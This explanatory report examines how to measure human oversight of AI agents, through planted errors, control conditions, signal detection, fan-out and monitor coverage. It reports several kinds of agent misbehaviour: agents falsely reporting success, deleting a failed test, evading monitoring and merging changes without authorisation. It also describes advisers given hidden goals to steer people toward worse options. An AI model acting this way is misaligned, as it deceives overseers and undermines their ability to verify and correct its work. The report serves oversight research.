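Analysts who already had a view deferred to the agent somewhat less, but still often. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own, the analyst switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed, compared with 6% if it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing an analysis plan. When the agent argued for something different on two of the decisions, the analyst told it to go ahead with what it recommended.

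#### The final recommendation

A coin flip also set the agent's opinion on whether to expand the service, but this opinion had a weaker direct influence on the analysts. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is compatible with no direct effect, but also with a substantial one that 50 people were too few to establish.

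By that stage, the analyst's estimate was either above or below the board's threshold, which left less room for persuasion, but the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's coin-flip preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An exploratory result from so few people deserves less weight than the 86%, but it fits the way the task worked, because an agent that had already influenced how the analyst measured success had less need to argue about the conclusion.

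#### The late registration

Researchers often register an analysis plan before they collect data, so they can't choose whichever method gives the most striking result. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered theirs after the first 17 of the 50 participants had begun.

This hardly threatens the main result. If those 17 people had followed the agent on all four of their decisions, they would account for 68 of the roughly 172 choices that matched its preference. The other 33 people would then have followed it in 104 of their 132 decisions, or 79%, still far above one half. The main measure also leaves little room to choose a method that favors the result, since it counts how often people's choices matched a coin flip. The late registration matters more for results near the threshold, such as the direct effect on the final recommendation, where a small change in method could alter the conclusion.

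#### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Slightly more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions rated their confidence about as high as those who resisted at least once, with averages of 71 and 73 out of 100.

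新智元 overstates this by comparing it to planting an idea in someone's mind. The agent argued openly and honestly, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. People naturally repeat arguments they find convincing, and the analysts were asked for their reasons, not where those reasons came from. An analyst could therefore leave out the agent without hiding anything or being confused about what had happened.

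To a manager, those explanations look like evidence that a qualified person weighed both options, but in many cases the person had heard a good case for only one. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on choices its author barely considered. Checking the code and calculations would not reveal this, because both can be correct.

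#### Does it matter if neither choice is wrong?

Both options were defensible, so no analyst made an error merely by following the agent, and taking advice on a close call can be a sensible way to save time. The 50 analysts who used the agent finished in a median of 65 minutes, and three of them made a serious error. The 11 who worked without it took a median of 90 minutes, and six of them made a serious error. Those 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in skill or habits, but their results give no reason to think that people would do better alone.

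One analyst who follows an agent on a close decision does little harm, but the risk grows when many people use the same model. With no instructions about what to favour, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that teams using one model could reach a false consensus. Ten reports might agree because ten analysts had accepted the same default, and a reader would mistake them for ten independent judgements.

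The 86% figure may not apply elsewhere. Most agents aren't instructed to argue for one side, and an agent that presented both options might have much less influence. The trial used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts were new to farming. Almost a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. Marit knows Pellworth's software well and may stick to her own view more often, though she also has less time to form one.

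### Missing a harm and adopting a judgement

A supervisor can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Marit might catch a planted command to delete the appointments table every time. We couldn't judge her review of June's fix for the duplicate reminders from that, because reading the two changed lines more closely would not have made her think of the discarded alternative.

Expertise may also do more to make people check an agent's work than to protect them from its influence. IT之家 reports that in the coin-flip trial, neither research experience, education nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more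 likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and completed less as a result.

The two results can both be right. An expert who examines invalid work can find the flaw in it, but when both options are sound, her expertise gives her no obvious reason to reject the one the agent prefers. The studies had 50 and 20 participants, so this explanation is only a possibility.

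People can also adopt an AI system's preference even when another option is clearly better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. The participants rated four options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be the best, but two of the three advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse one.

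Those two advisers raised roughly five- to eightfold the odds that a participant would prefer a worse option. Giving an adviser explicit manipulation techniques as well as the hidden goal did not reliably increase the effect. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of decision.

The decisions were hypothetical, and the participants were not professionals accountable for their work. Some said, without prompting, that the adviser might have ulterior motives, whereas nobody in the coin-flip trial guessed that the agent's opinions had been assigned. One difference is that Sabour and colleagues' advisers pushed options with real faults, which people could notice. Marit would have much less to notice if an agent steered her between two good fixes.

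## How can effective human control be measured?

A supervisor may notice bad actions but fail to understand them or change the outcome in time. An engineer who recognises every dangerous command has no control over an agent that finishes before she opens the log, so her catch rate (the share of bad actions she recognises) isn't enough to measure control.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that people rarely ask whether adequate oversight of a given system is possible. Guidelines and product messages tell users to check an agent's work for mistakes but give them almost no means of doing so. Before measuring how well Marit supervises, Pellworth has to ask whether anyone in her position could supervise adequately.

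### Conditions for effective control

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account, a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she has an action available that would avert the harm.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and choose that action.
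- Self-control: she can decide to take the action and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option", because the supervisor only seems able to influence the system. Self-control includes staying attentive to the task. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. On this view, Marit's inattention in May counts against the arrangement at Pellworth as much as against her.

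Intentions are the hardest to observe. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from supervising badly, but suggests that work that motivates people makes good intentions more likely. Pellworth can at least check whether Marit has a reason to overlook problems, such as a bonus that depends on how many changes she accepts.

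Asking supervisors whether they have control helps a little, because people can sometimes tell when they lack power. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. But people are worse at noticing influence. In the coin-flip trial, analysts who followed the agent on every decision were about as confident as those who resisted.

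Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, consider everyone who designs and uses a system, not only its supervisor. Writing mainly about weapons, they set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible.

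They explain tracking with a program that tells photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classifies every new picture correctly, but then someone notices that it relies on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. It would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. Pellworth's agent could have a similar fault. If it deletes any table with "test" in the name, it will work correctly until somebody stores real bookings in such a table.

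Sterz and colleagues require a supervisor who can act, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system without deciding each action at the time. During Pellworth's night runs, nobody can step in during the two seconds it takes to delete a table, so any control over that action has to come from how people set up the agent beforehand. Tracking and tracing are better suited to checking this kind of control, but they do not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both.

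None of these authors offers a scoring method, but each condition suggests something Pellworth could observe.

| Condition | What Pellworth could observe |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether the stop button halts a test job in time, including any work the agent has passed to sub-agents |
| Epistemic access | Whether Marit can say what the agent is doing, and what it would affect, when someone pauses it |
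| Self-control | Whether she still catches bad actions late in a long session, and acts on what she notices |
| Fitting intentions | Whether she loses money or misses a deadline by stopping the agent |
| Tracking | Whether the agent refuses to delete a table once it holds real bookings, whatever the table's name |
| Tracing | Whether one person can list everything the agent could do tonight and accepts responsibility for it |

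Pellworth would probably fail the last test in December. Marit knows about the database password and her colleague knows about the rule for Python, but nobody has considered the two together.

### Telling harmful commands from harmless ones

A reviewer can catch every bad action by refusing everything. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as reading radar screens, accounts for this by counting both the bad actions a reviewer approves and the good ones they refuse.

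| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless command | False alarm | Correct approval |

The hit rate, H, or catch rate, is the share of harmful commands that the reviewer refuses. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless commands that she refuses.

The theory assumes that every command gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Harmful commands look more dangerous on average, but some look routine, and some harmless commands look alarming. In the simplest version, the impressions from harmful and harmless commands form two bell curves of equal width. The reviewer refuses any command that looks more dangerous than her personal threshold.

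Two numbers then describe her decisions. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, she can't tell the groups apart. Bias, written c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to her threshold. A positive c means she is reluctant to refuse.

Both come from H and F by way of a function called z, which turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 0.5 is at the centre, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.84) about +1. The formulas are:

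d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

In Anthropic's August experiment, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so H is 0.136. Anthropic did not publish a matching false-alarm rate. One substitute is the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. With F at 0.03:

d′ = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

c = −(−1.10 − 1.88) ÷ 2 = 1.49

A d′ of 0.78 means that the two curves overlap heavily, and the value of c shows that the testers were strongly reluctant to refuse. If that reluctance disappeared (a c of zero) and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would catch about 65% of dangerous commands but also refuse about 35% of harmless ones. At January's volume of 1,000 commands a day, Marit would refuse about 350 harmless commands daily. Telling people to refuse more often is therefore a poor substitute for helping them distinguish dangerous commands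 from harmless ones.

For testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, H was about 0.05. If F stays at 0.03, d′ falls to 0.24, close to the 0 expected from guessing.

These results are only illustrative, because F comes from different people doing different work. It also counts refusals that have nothing to do with danger. The rate for ordinary users isn't fixed, either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, put approvals at 93%, which would make F about 0.07. Sensitivity depends heavily on the choice:

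| Assumed F | d′ when H = 0.136 | d′ when H = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 0.07 | 0.38 | −0.17 |

A negative d′ would mean that people refuse harmful commands less often than harmless ones. That is hard to believe when the commands are this dangerous, which suggests that 7% is too high for the testers who had answered many prompts.

Without the right F, we also can't tell what went wrong as the sessions went on. Early in a session, H was about 0.17, which gives a d′ of 0.93 if testers refused 3% of harmless commands (F = 0.03). If testers later in a session refused only 0.5% of harmless commands, their d′ would also be 0.93, meaning they were just as able to recognise danger but less willing to refuse. The two explanations for why searchers miss rare targets raise a similar question.

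The theory also fits badly if some reviewers never read the commands they approve. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), in which the software vendor Unless argues against relying on prompts, describes a permission prompt as a queue that people learn to clear. Someone who is just clearing a queue forms no impression of danger to compare with a threshold. If one tester in seven read everything and the rest read nothing, a d′ of 0.78 would describe none of them. Pellworth therefore needs separate figures for each reviewer. It can find F by having Marit note why she refuses a command and asking a colleague whether the command was harmful.

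### Planting errors

Measuring H is harder because nobody knows how many harmful commands Marit has missed. Airports faced the same problem with luggage screening. For more than two decades, many have used threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. The screener responds as she would to a real threat, and the software records the result and tells her the picture was a test. The airport learns how often she catches threats during ordinary shifts, when real ones almost never appear.

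*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test for companies that use AI in their own research. Testers would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses or manipulate test results in a sealed-off copy of the company's working environment. The company would then report the share of these actions that its checks detected, overall and for each kind of task.

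Chan and colleagues point out that this measures oversight capacity, or what the checks can achieve. A company may achieve less in practice, for instance because it decides that full review costs too much. An error planted in Marit's ordinary queue comes closer to measuring what she actually achieves, because she reviews it amid her other work without knowing it is a test. The planted error has to be harmless if she approves it, as Anthropic's was.

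#### How many errors to plant

Suppose Pellworth wants to know whether Marit catches more than 95% of a certain kind of error. If her true rate were exactly 95%, she would catch two errors in a row with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, and n in a row with a probability of 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. Pellworth needs that probability to fall below 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4

Pellworth needs 59 planted errors. If Marit catches all of them, Pellworth can be 95% confident that her catch rate is above 95%. Confirming a higher catch rate would take many more planted errors.

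| Catch rate to establish | Planted errors needed, all caught |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

If the reviewer misses one error, Pellworth needs to add 93 errors instead of 59 to show a 95% catch rate. Pellworth has to choose how many errors to use before it starts, because if it keeps adding them until the result looks good, a mediocre reviewer will eventually pass.

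Showing that a reviewer is poor takes far fewer planted errors. If Marit catches 3 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 3% to 38%. That is too wide to compare her with a colleague, but it rules out that she catches most errors.

Planting 59 errors at one per working day takes about twelve weeks. The supplier may replace the model in that time, and Marit's habits may change, so the result is only an average over that period.

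#### Predictable and unrepresentative errors

The calculation holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If every planted error is an obvious command to delete a database, 59 catches show only that Marit recognises obvious deletions. A mixed set can also mislead. If 50 of the 59 errors are obvious and nine are subtle, catching all nine shows only that her catch rate for subtle errors is above 72%. Pellworth should report each kind separately, as Chan and colleagues suggest, and plant more of the kinds that would do the most damage.

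Real sessions are a good source of test material. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 of them for the research organisation Transluce. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests. Others merged changes without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. A false report of success is a much harder test for Marit than a plainly destructive command, and probably closer to what she will meet.

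Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. If the tests always arrive after lunch, or mention a folder that doesn't exist, Marit may catch all of them and still miss real errors. Pellworth should vary their timing and wording, and have someone who doesn't work with Marit write them.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people are better at detecting errors when they are more common, as the search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues showed. One planted error among December's 120 daily approvals is a rate of about 0.8%, which may be many times the real rate. If so, Marit's score will be better than her performance before the tests began. Pellworth may welcome the extra vigilance, but it should not assume that the score will hold after the tests stop.

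Knowing about the tests could also make Marit refuse anything unusual. Her catch rate would then rise even if her judgement didn't improve, so Pellworth should track her false alarms throughout.

### What the supervisor knows

A planted error shows whether Marit refused a command but reveals little about what she understood. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests understanding directly. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks the operator what was happening. The experimenter then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation. Kaber and Endsley used this approach with the students in their box-clearing task.

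An agent is easier to freeze than an aircraft, because it can usually wait between two commands. A colleague could pause Marit's agent a few times a week, hide its output and ask one question about each part of situation awareness:

- Perceiving: which database is the agent connected to?
- Understanding: why has it added a rule to resend failed reminders?
- Predicting: what state will the records be in if you stop it now?

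The right answers come from the logs and settings. The questions should have more than two possible answers, since a supervisor who knows nothing would get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. They should also be about facts that would change her decision. Marit doesn't need to remember file names, but she does need to know whether the agent can reach live patient records.

Like planted errors, this method is weakened because supervisors pay closer attention when they expect to be tested. It also depends on memory, and Marit may have forgotten which database the agent was using but know exactly where to find out, which in software she often has time to do. For slow work, a fairer version would let her use the logs and would record how long she takes. Neither version shows whether she would act on what she knows.

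### Acting in time

Whether an intervention succeeds depends on how quickly the harm develops. A useful measure is the time left over:

margin = time until the harm is unacceptable − (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

Suppose the agent starts sending reminders with the wrong appointment times, 100 a minute. Pellworth has decided that its staff could correct no more than 500 by telephone, so the harm becomes unacceptable after five minutes. Marit notices after two minutes, takes two more to work out what is wrong, and stops the agent in 30 seconds, which leaves a margin of half a minute. If she had been in a meeting and noticed after four minutes, her margin would have been minus one and a half minutes, and 150 more patients would have received a wrong time than the staff could call.

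Pellworth can measure effective human control with drills on a copy of the system. It should report how many drills ended with time to spare, because an average can hide the worst failures. If Marit notices three faults out of ten, each within two minutes, her average time to notice is two minutes or less, because the average leaves out the seven she never noticed.

The drills should test the stop button as well as the person. An agent may have started other programs or passed tasks to sub-agents that may keep running after the main agent stops. Whether the person has causal power, in Sterz and colleagues' sense, depends on whether the reminders stop going out, whatever the screen shows.

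Stopping the agent may leave a job half done. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by a member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, proposes measuring how easily people can take back control if they need to, and how much their skills decay as they use AI. A takeover drill for Marit might begin with a database change the agent left half finished. She would have to work out which records it had altered, restore any that were wrong and finish the job by hand. Pellworth would write the scoring rules in advance, giving marks for diagnosing the problem correctly, recovering records and causing no new damage.

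Repeating the drill every few months could reveal a loss of skill, but only if each version is new to her and about equally hard. Otherwise, practice may hide the decline. A colleague who still does such work by hand could take the same drills for comparison, since a poor score may just mean the drill was too difficult.

### Whether review improves the result

Influence measures how often a supervisor's review improves the outcome. She might notice errors, understand the work and act quickly but still have little influence if the tests would have caught the same errors an hour later, or if her corrections are no better than the agent's version.

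Companies often count overrides instead, which are the times a person refuses, corrects or stops the agent. This count is easy to collect but as hard to interpret as the interruption rates for Claude Code. It can rise just because the supervisor becomes fussier about style. It also includes interventions that came too late, and refusals after which the agent did the same thing another way.

To find Marit's influence, Pellworth could keep two copies of every change, one from before her review and one from after. An engineer from another team then compares them without knowing which is which. The results for 200 changes might look like this:

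| What Marit did | Result | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Altered the change | Better | 12 |
| Altered the change | No real difference | 14 |
| Altered the change | Worse | 4 |
| Accepted it as it was | Sound | 160 |
| Accepted it as it was | Had a serious fault | 10 |

Marit overrode the agent 30 times, or in 15% of cases. Her review made 12 changes better and four worse, for a net gain of eight, or 4%. If the 12 improvements all corrected serious faults, she fixed 12 of the 22 faulty changes. A colleague could have the same 15% override rate with no net gain.

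The comparison relies on the second engineer to recognise a fault, and he may miss the same faults as Marit. Faults found months later can show what both engineers missed. Chan and colleagues recommend looking back at AI-generated work and recording the share with defects at each level of oversight. They expect this to take more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend to companies.

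However, simply comparing those shares can be badly misleading. Pellworth sends its riskiest changes for the closest review, so closely reviewed work may contain more defects than unchecked work even if the review helps. For changes that are easy to undo, Pellworth could solve this problem by choosing at random which ones Marit reviews, then comparing the defect rates. If 6% of unreviewed changes and 4% of reviewed ones were defective, her review would have prevented a third of the defects in the changes she reviewed.

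To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level, Pellworth would need about 1,900 changes in each group, or roughly nine months of work at 20 changes a day. It also could not ethically leave dangerous changes unreviewed for an experiment, so the result would cover only the changes where review matters least.

Influence is also the only one of these measures that applies to choices between defensible options, such as June's fix for the duplicate reminders. For a random sample of problems, Pellworth could ask her to write down her own diagnosis before she reads the agent's explanation. If the final fix follows her diagnosis about as often as the agent's when the two differ, she is contributing her own judgement. Someone would still have to compare the results to find out whether her judgement is better.

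### Coverage and effectiveness

Large companies already publish figures about oversight that are easy to read as measures of control. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released a measurement of agent oversight alongside its index of AI-led research. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company described its methods so that other leading AI companies could measure the same things.

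PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, gives Anthropic's results for August. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most used internal platform. Anthropic monitored 100% of agent actions and blocked 0.002% of them. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

Passing every action through a monitor is a real achievement with that many agents, and it matters because a monitor can't catch actions that bypass it. But full coverage doesn't measure effectiveness, which is the share of bad actions that something stops. Calculating that share requires the total number of bad actions, which neither the coverage figure nor the number of blocks provides.

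Suppose there are 10 million actions, all monitored. A block rate of 0.002% means 200 blocks, and for simplicity we assume that every block was justified. The table shows two situations that would produce the same published figures.

| | Few bad actions | Many bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions monitored | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Actions blocked | 200 | 200 |
| Bad actions in total | 250 | 10,000 |
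| Bad actions that went ahead | 50 | 9,800 |
| Share of bad actions stopped | 80% | 2% |

A low block rate may therefore come from well-behaved agents or from a monitor that misses nearly everything. Outside estimates of misbehaviour can't be used to tell which. Zhang's 2% is a share of sessions, and a session may contain hundreds of actions. If each session had 500 actions, and each affected session contained one serious evasion of monitoring, these evasions would make up 0.004% of actions. That happens to be close to Anthropic's block rate, but the sessions came from other people's agents, so the two numbers can't be combined into a catch rate.

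The share of bad actions stopped depends on three steps:

share stopped = share of bad actions monitored × share of those detected × share of those stopped in time

With complete monitoring, a detection rate of 60% and half of the detected actions stopped in time, the result is 1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Full coverage determines only the first number. Incomplete coverage can also be much worse than its percentage suggests. If Pellworth monitored 95% of its agent's actions but not those in the live database, it might monitor none of the actions that could harm a patient.

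monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, separate these questions in a plan for outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies. One claim to test is that monitors cover every setting in which a company uses agents internally. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. They list trust in the monitor as a claim of its own, since developers often build monitors from their own models. Such a monitor might have the same blind spots as the agent it watches. Their plan deals with noticing and disclosing misbehaviour, and deliberately leaves out blocking, so a monitor could pass all of its tests and still raise the alarm too late.

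The 50 human reviews a week depend on the same chain. If the monitor selects the cases, people never see the bad actions it misses, however carefully they read the ones it selects. Anthropic also tracks how long reviews take and how often cases go to a person. Review time affects whether anyone could step in before the harm was done, but a quick review can still reach the wrong conclusion.

According to PyTorchKR, outsiders could verify the oversight figures if the company published its detection rates for known misbehaviour and let independent teams attack the system. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Planted errors would let them estimate the share of bad actions that the monitor stops. If it stopped 95% of realistic planted errors, 200 justified blocks would imply about 211 bad actions, of which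 11 went ahead. If it stopped half, the same 200 blocks would imply that 200 other bad actions went ahead.

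## How many agents can one person supervise?

Planted errors and takeover drills would show how well Marit supervises one agent. If Pellworth gives her several, each gets only part of her attention. Armed forces have a similar problem with drones. Each drone has often needed several operators, and *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes military efforts to have one operator control many drones instead.

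### Fan-out

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it back on course.

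fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots a person can attend to while the first works alone, and adding 1 includes the first robot.

An AI agent's neglect time is how long it can work before someone needs to check or redirect it. Interaction time is how long the whole check takes, including picking the agent to look at, recalling what it was doing, judging the work and writing the next instruction.

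Suppose each of Marit's agents can work for 20 minutes between reviews, and a review takes her 5 minutes:

20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5

She can keep five agents busy. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the result is 2.3, so she can manage only two.

Now suppose she runs ten. To keep them all working, she has to review each one during the time that the other nine leave her:

20 ÷ (10 − 1) = 2.2 minutes

Pellworth hasn't changed any rules, and Marit still reviews everything, but she spends about two minutes on each piece of work when it needs 15.

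She could refuse to hurry and spend 5 minutes on each review. A round of ten agents would then take 50 minutes, with each agent idle for 25 of them, so ten agents would finish no more work than five. She would still be under pressure to hurry, because everyone at Pellworth can see idle agents but not what she misses in a hurried review.

The formula doesn't separate a quick review from a careless one. If Marit approves each piece of work in two seconds, her fan-out is 601. Trust can also inflate neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who trust a robot less step in sooner, which shortens the neglect time that researchers measure from actual use. By the same reasoning, if Marit comes to trust her agents more and leaves them alone for longer, her measured fan-out rises even if the agents are no better. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent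 Teams* (Perkins, 2025) similarly argues that older fan-out models make overly optimistic predictions because their variables mix up what a robot can do with how its operator behaves.

Pellworth should therefore base both numbers on the quality of the work. Interaction time should be the time Marit needs to catch most planted errors, and neglect time should end when the work goes wrong, which may be well before the agent stops. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that rapidly approaches its target while heading into a dead end. A coding agent can likewise keep making tests pass for 20 minutes even though it misread the task in the sixth minute, in which case its neglect time was six minutes.

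Many agents can't be left alone for long. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. Someone who needs a minute to read each result therefore has a fan-out of 1.75, which means they can't keep a second agent fully busy.

### Why the real limit is lower

A person who reviews one agent's work for 5 minutes after every 20 minutes it runs has 80% of her time free, and an obvious use for that time is supervising more agents. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, noted the same trend in robotics. In an earlier experiment by Crandall and Goodrich, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot from a distance. When the robot was more autonomous, they did many more sums, and did them slightly better. However, the experiment had very few participants, and a sum is easy to interrupt and resume, unlike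 the supervision of another agent's half-finished database change.

The formula also assumes that no robot has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that predictions must include waiting, because a drone that waits too long may fail. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in lecture slides on that paper, list three kinds of wait: while the operator works out and solves the drone's problem, while the operator is busy with other drones, and while the operator has yet to respond to a new situation.

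Delays in responding can lower the limit considerably. If Marit takes 3 minutes to notice that an agent has finished, the 5-minute review becomes 8 minutes in the formula, and the limit falls from five agents to 20 ÷ 8 + 1, or 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell found that delays lowered the limit even under management by exception, where the automation does the routine work and the operator steps in only when needed. That arrangement should shorten the other waits, but lapses in situation awareness alone still cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36%. The percentage may not carry over from drones to software, but it gives a reason to doubt that removing permission prompts lets a person supervise as many agents as the simple formula predicts.

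A coding agent that pauses for review usually only delays its work, but one that keeps working, as Pellworth's does at night, may make a mistake worse.

Agents also finish at irregular times. Suppose Marit has five agents, which still work for 20 minutes on average and need an average of 5 minutes of review, but both times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. Under a standard queueing model with exponential distributions, an agent waits about 6 minutes on average before she starts its review. Marit has nothing to review for a fifth of the day, and at other times several agents need her at once. On average 3.2 agents are working, compared with four if the timing were perfectly regular. Some spare capacity is therefore useful. In simulations of several people sharing a group of robots, teams with spare capacity could outperform teams near their limit.

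Switching between agents adds to the interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich think that the effort of understanding each robot's situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. They also think this effort grows with the number of robots. If every additional agent adds half a minute to each of Marit's reviews, she can keep up with four agents instead of five.

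For all these reasons, fan-out is an upper limit. A company can look for the real limit by adding agents until the amount of sound work stops rising. Olsen and Goodrich propose this method and a second one, which is to give a person more robots than she can handle and count how many are working well at any moment. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses measurements of this kind to calculate interaction time, which is hard to observe directly because most of it is thinking.

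Logs give a rougher estimate of review time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) counts the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person was using several sessions. If Marit typed something in 24 windows on a day with 48 reviews, the estimate is about 5 minutes per review. This method counts a full ten minutes even if she only typed "yes", and leaves out half an hour of reading if she typed nothing during it.

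### Agent hours and reading time at Anthropic

Anthropic's study *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, puts the ratio at 19 to 1 in the research organisation.

These ratios compare agent hours with employee hours, so they don't measure fan-out. The agent hours cover sessions that employees started themselves and include the hours of every sub-agent, so a person who starts one session with six sub-agents may have only one result to review. The employee hours are the number of employees times 40 hours a week, including time in meetings. The count leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* points out, so the total number of agent hours is higher.

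Anthropic's main internal platform has about 30,000 agents active at once. The company has more than 3,500 employees, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, so there are roughly nine agents per employee. If the agents ran day and night while each person worked 40 hours a week, there would be about 36 for every person at work. Reviewing 36 agents for 5 minutes each would mean leaving every agent alone for almost three hours between reviews. Anthropic instead relies on automated monitoring for most of what the agents do.

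Agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. This would happen if one person supervised ten agents that each worked for 20 minutes and then needed a 10-minute review, because each round of reviews would take 100 minutes. It could also happen if people were away from their computers. The waiting is mildly reassuring because it means that many agents still stop for a person, but it doesn't show how carefully people review the agents' work.

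Nobody could read everything. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take to read a week of agent output, assuming 250 words a minute and three words for every four tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
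|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

For non-technical staff as a whole, reading it all would take half the working week.

Supervising agents doesn't require reading every word they write, since managers don't read every draft either. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and checking code takes longer. An engineer who reads for ten hours a week sees about 2% of the output, so the quality of supervision depends heavily on which parts they read.

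Employees increasingly use Claude to manage other agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in infrastructure teams. A classifier produced these figures from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats, so they measure what people use Claude for, although Hochstein takes them as an estimate of time spent. They include building dashboards and writing instructions for agents, but not the work engineers do when they read an agent's output without opening a chat.

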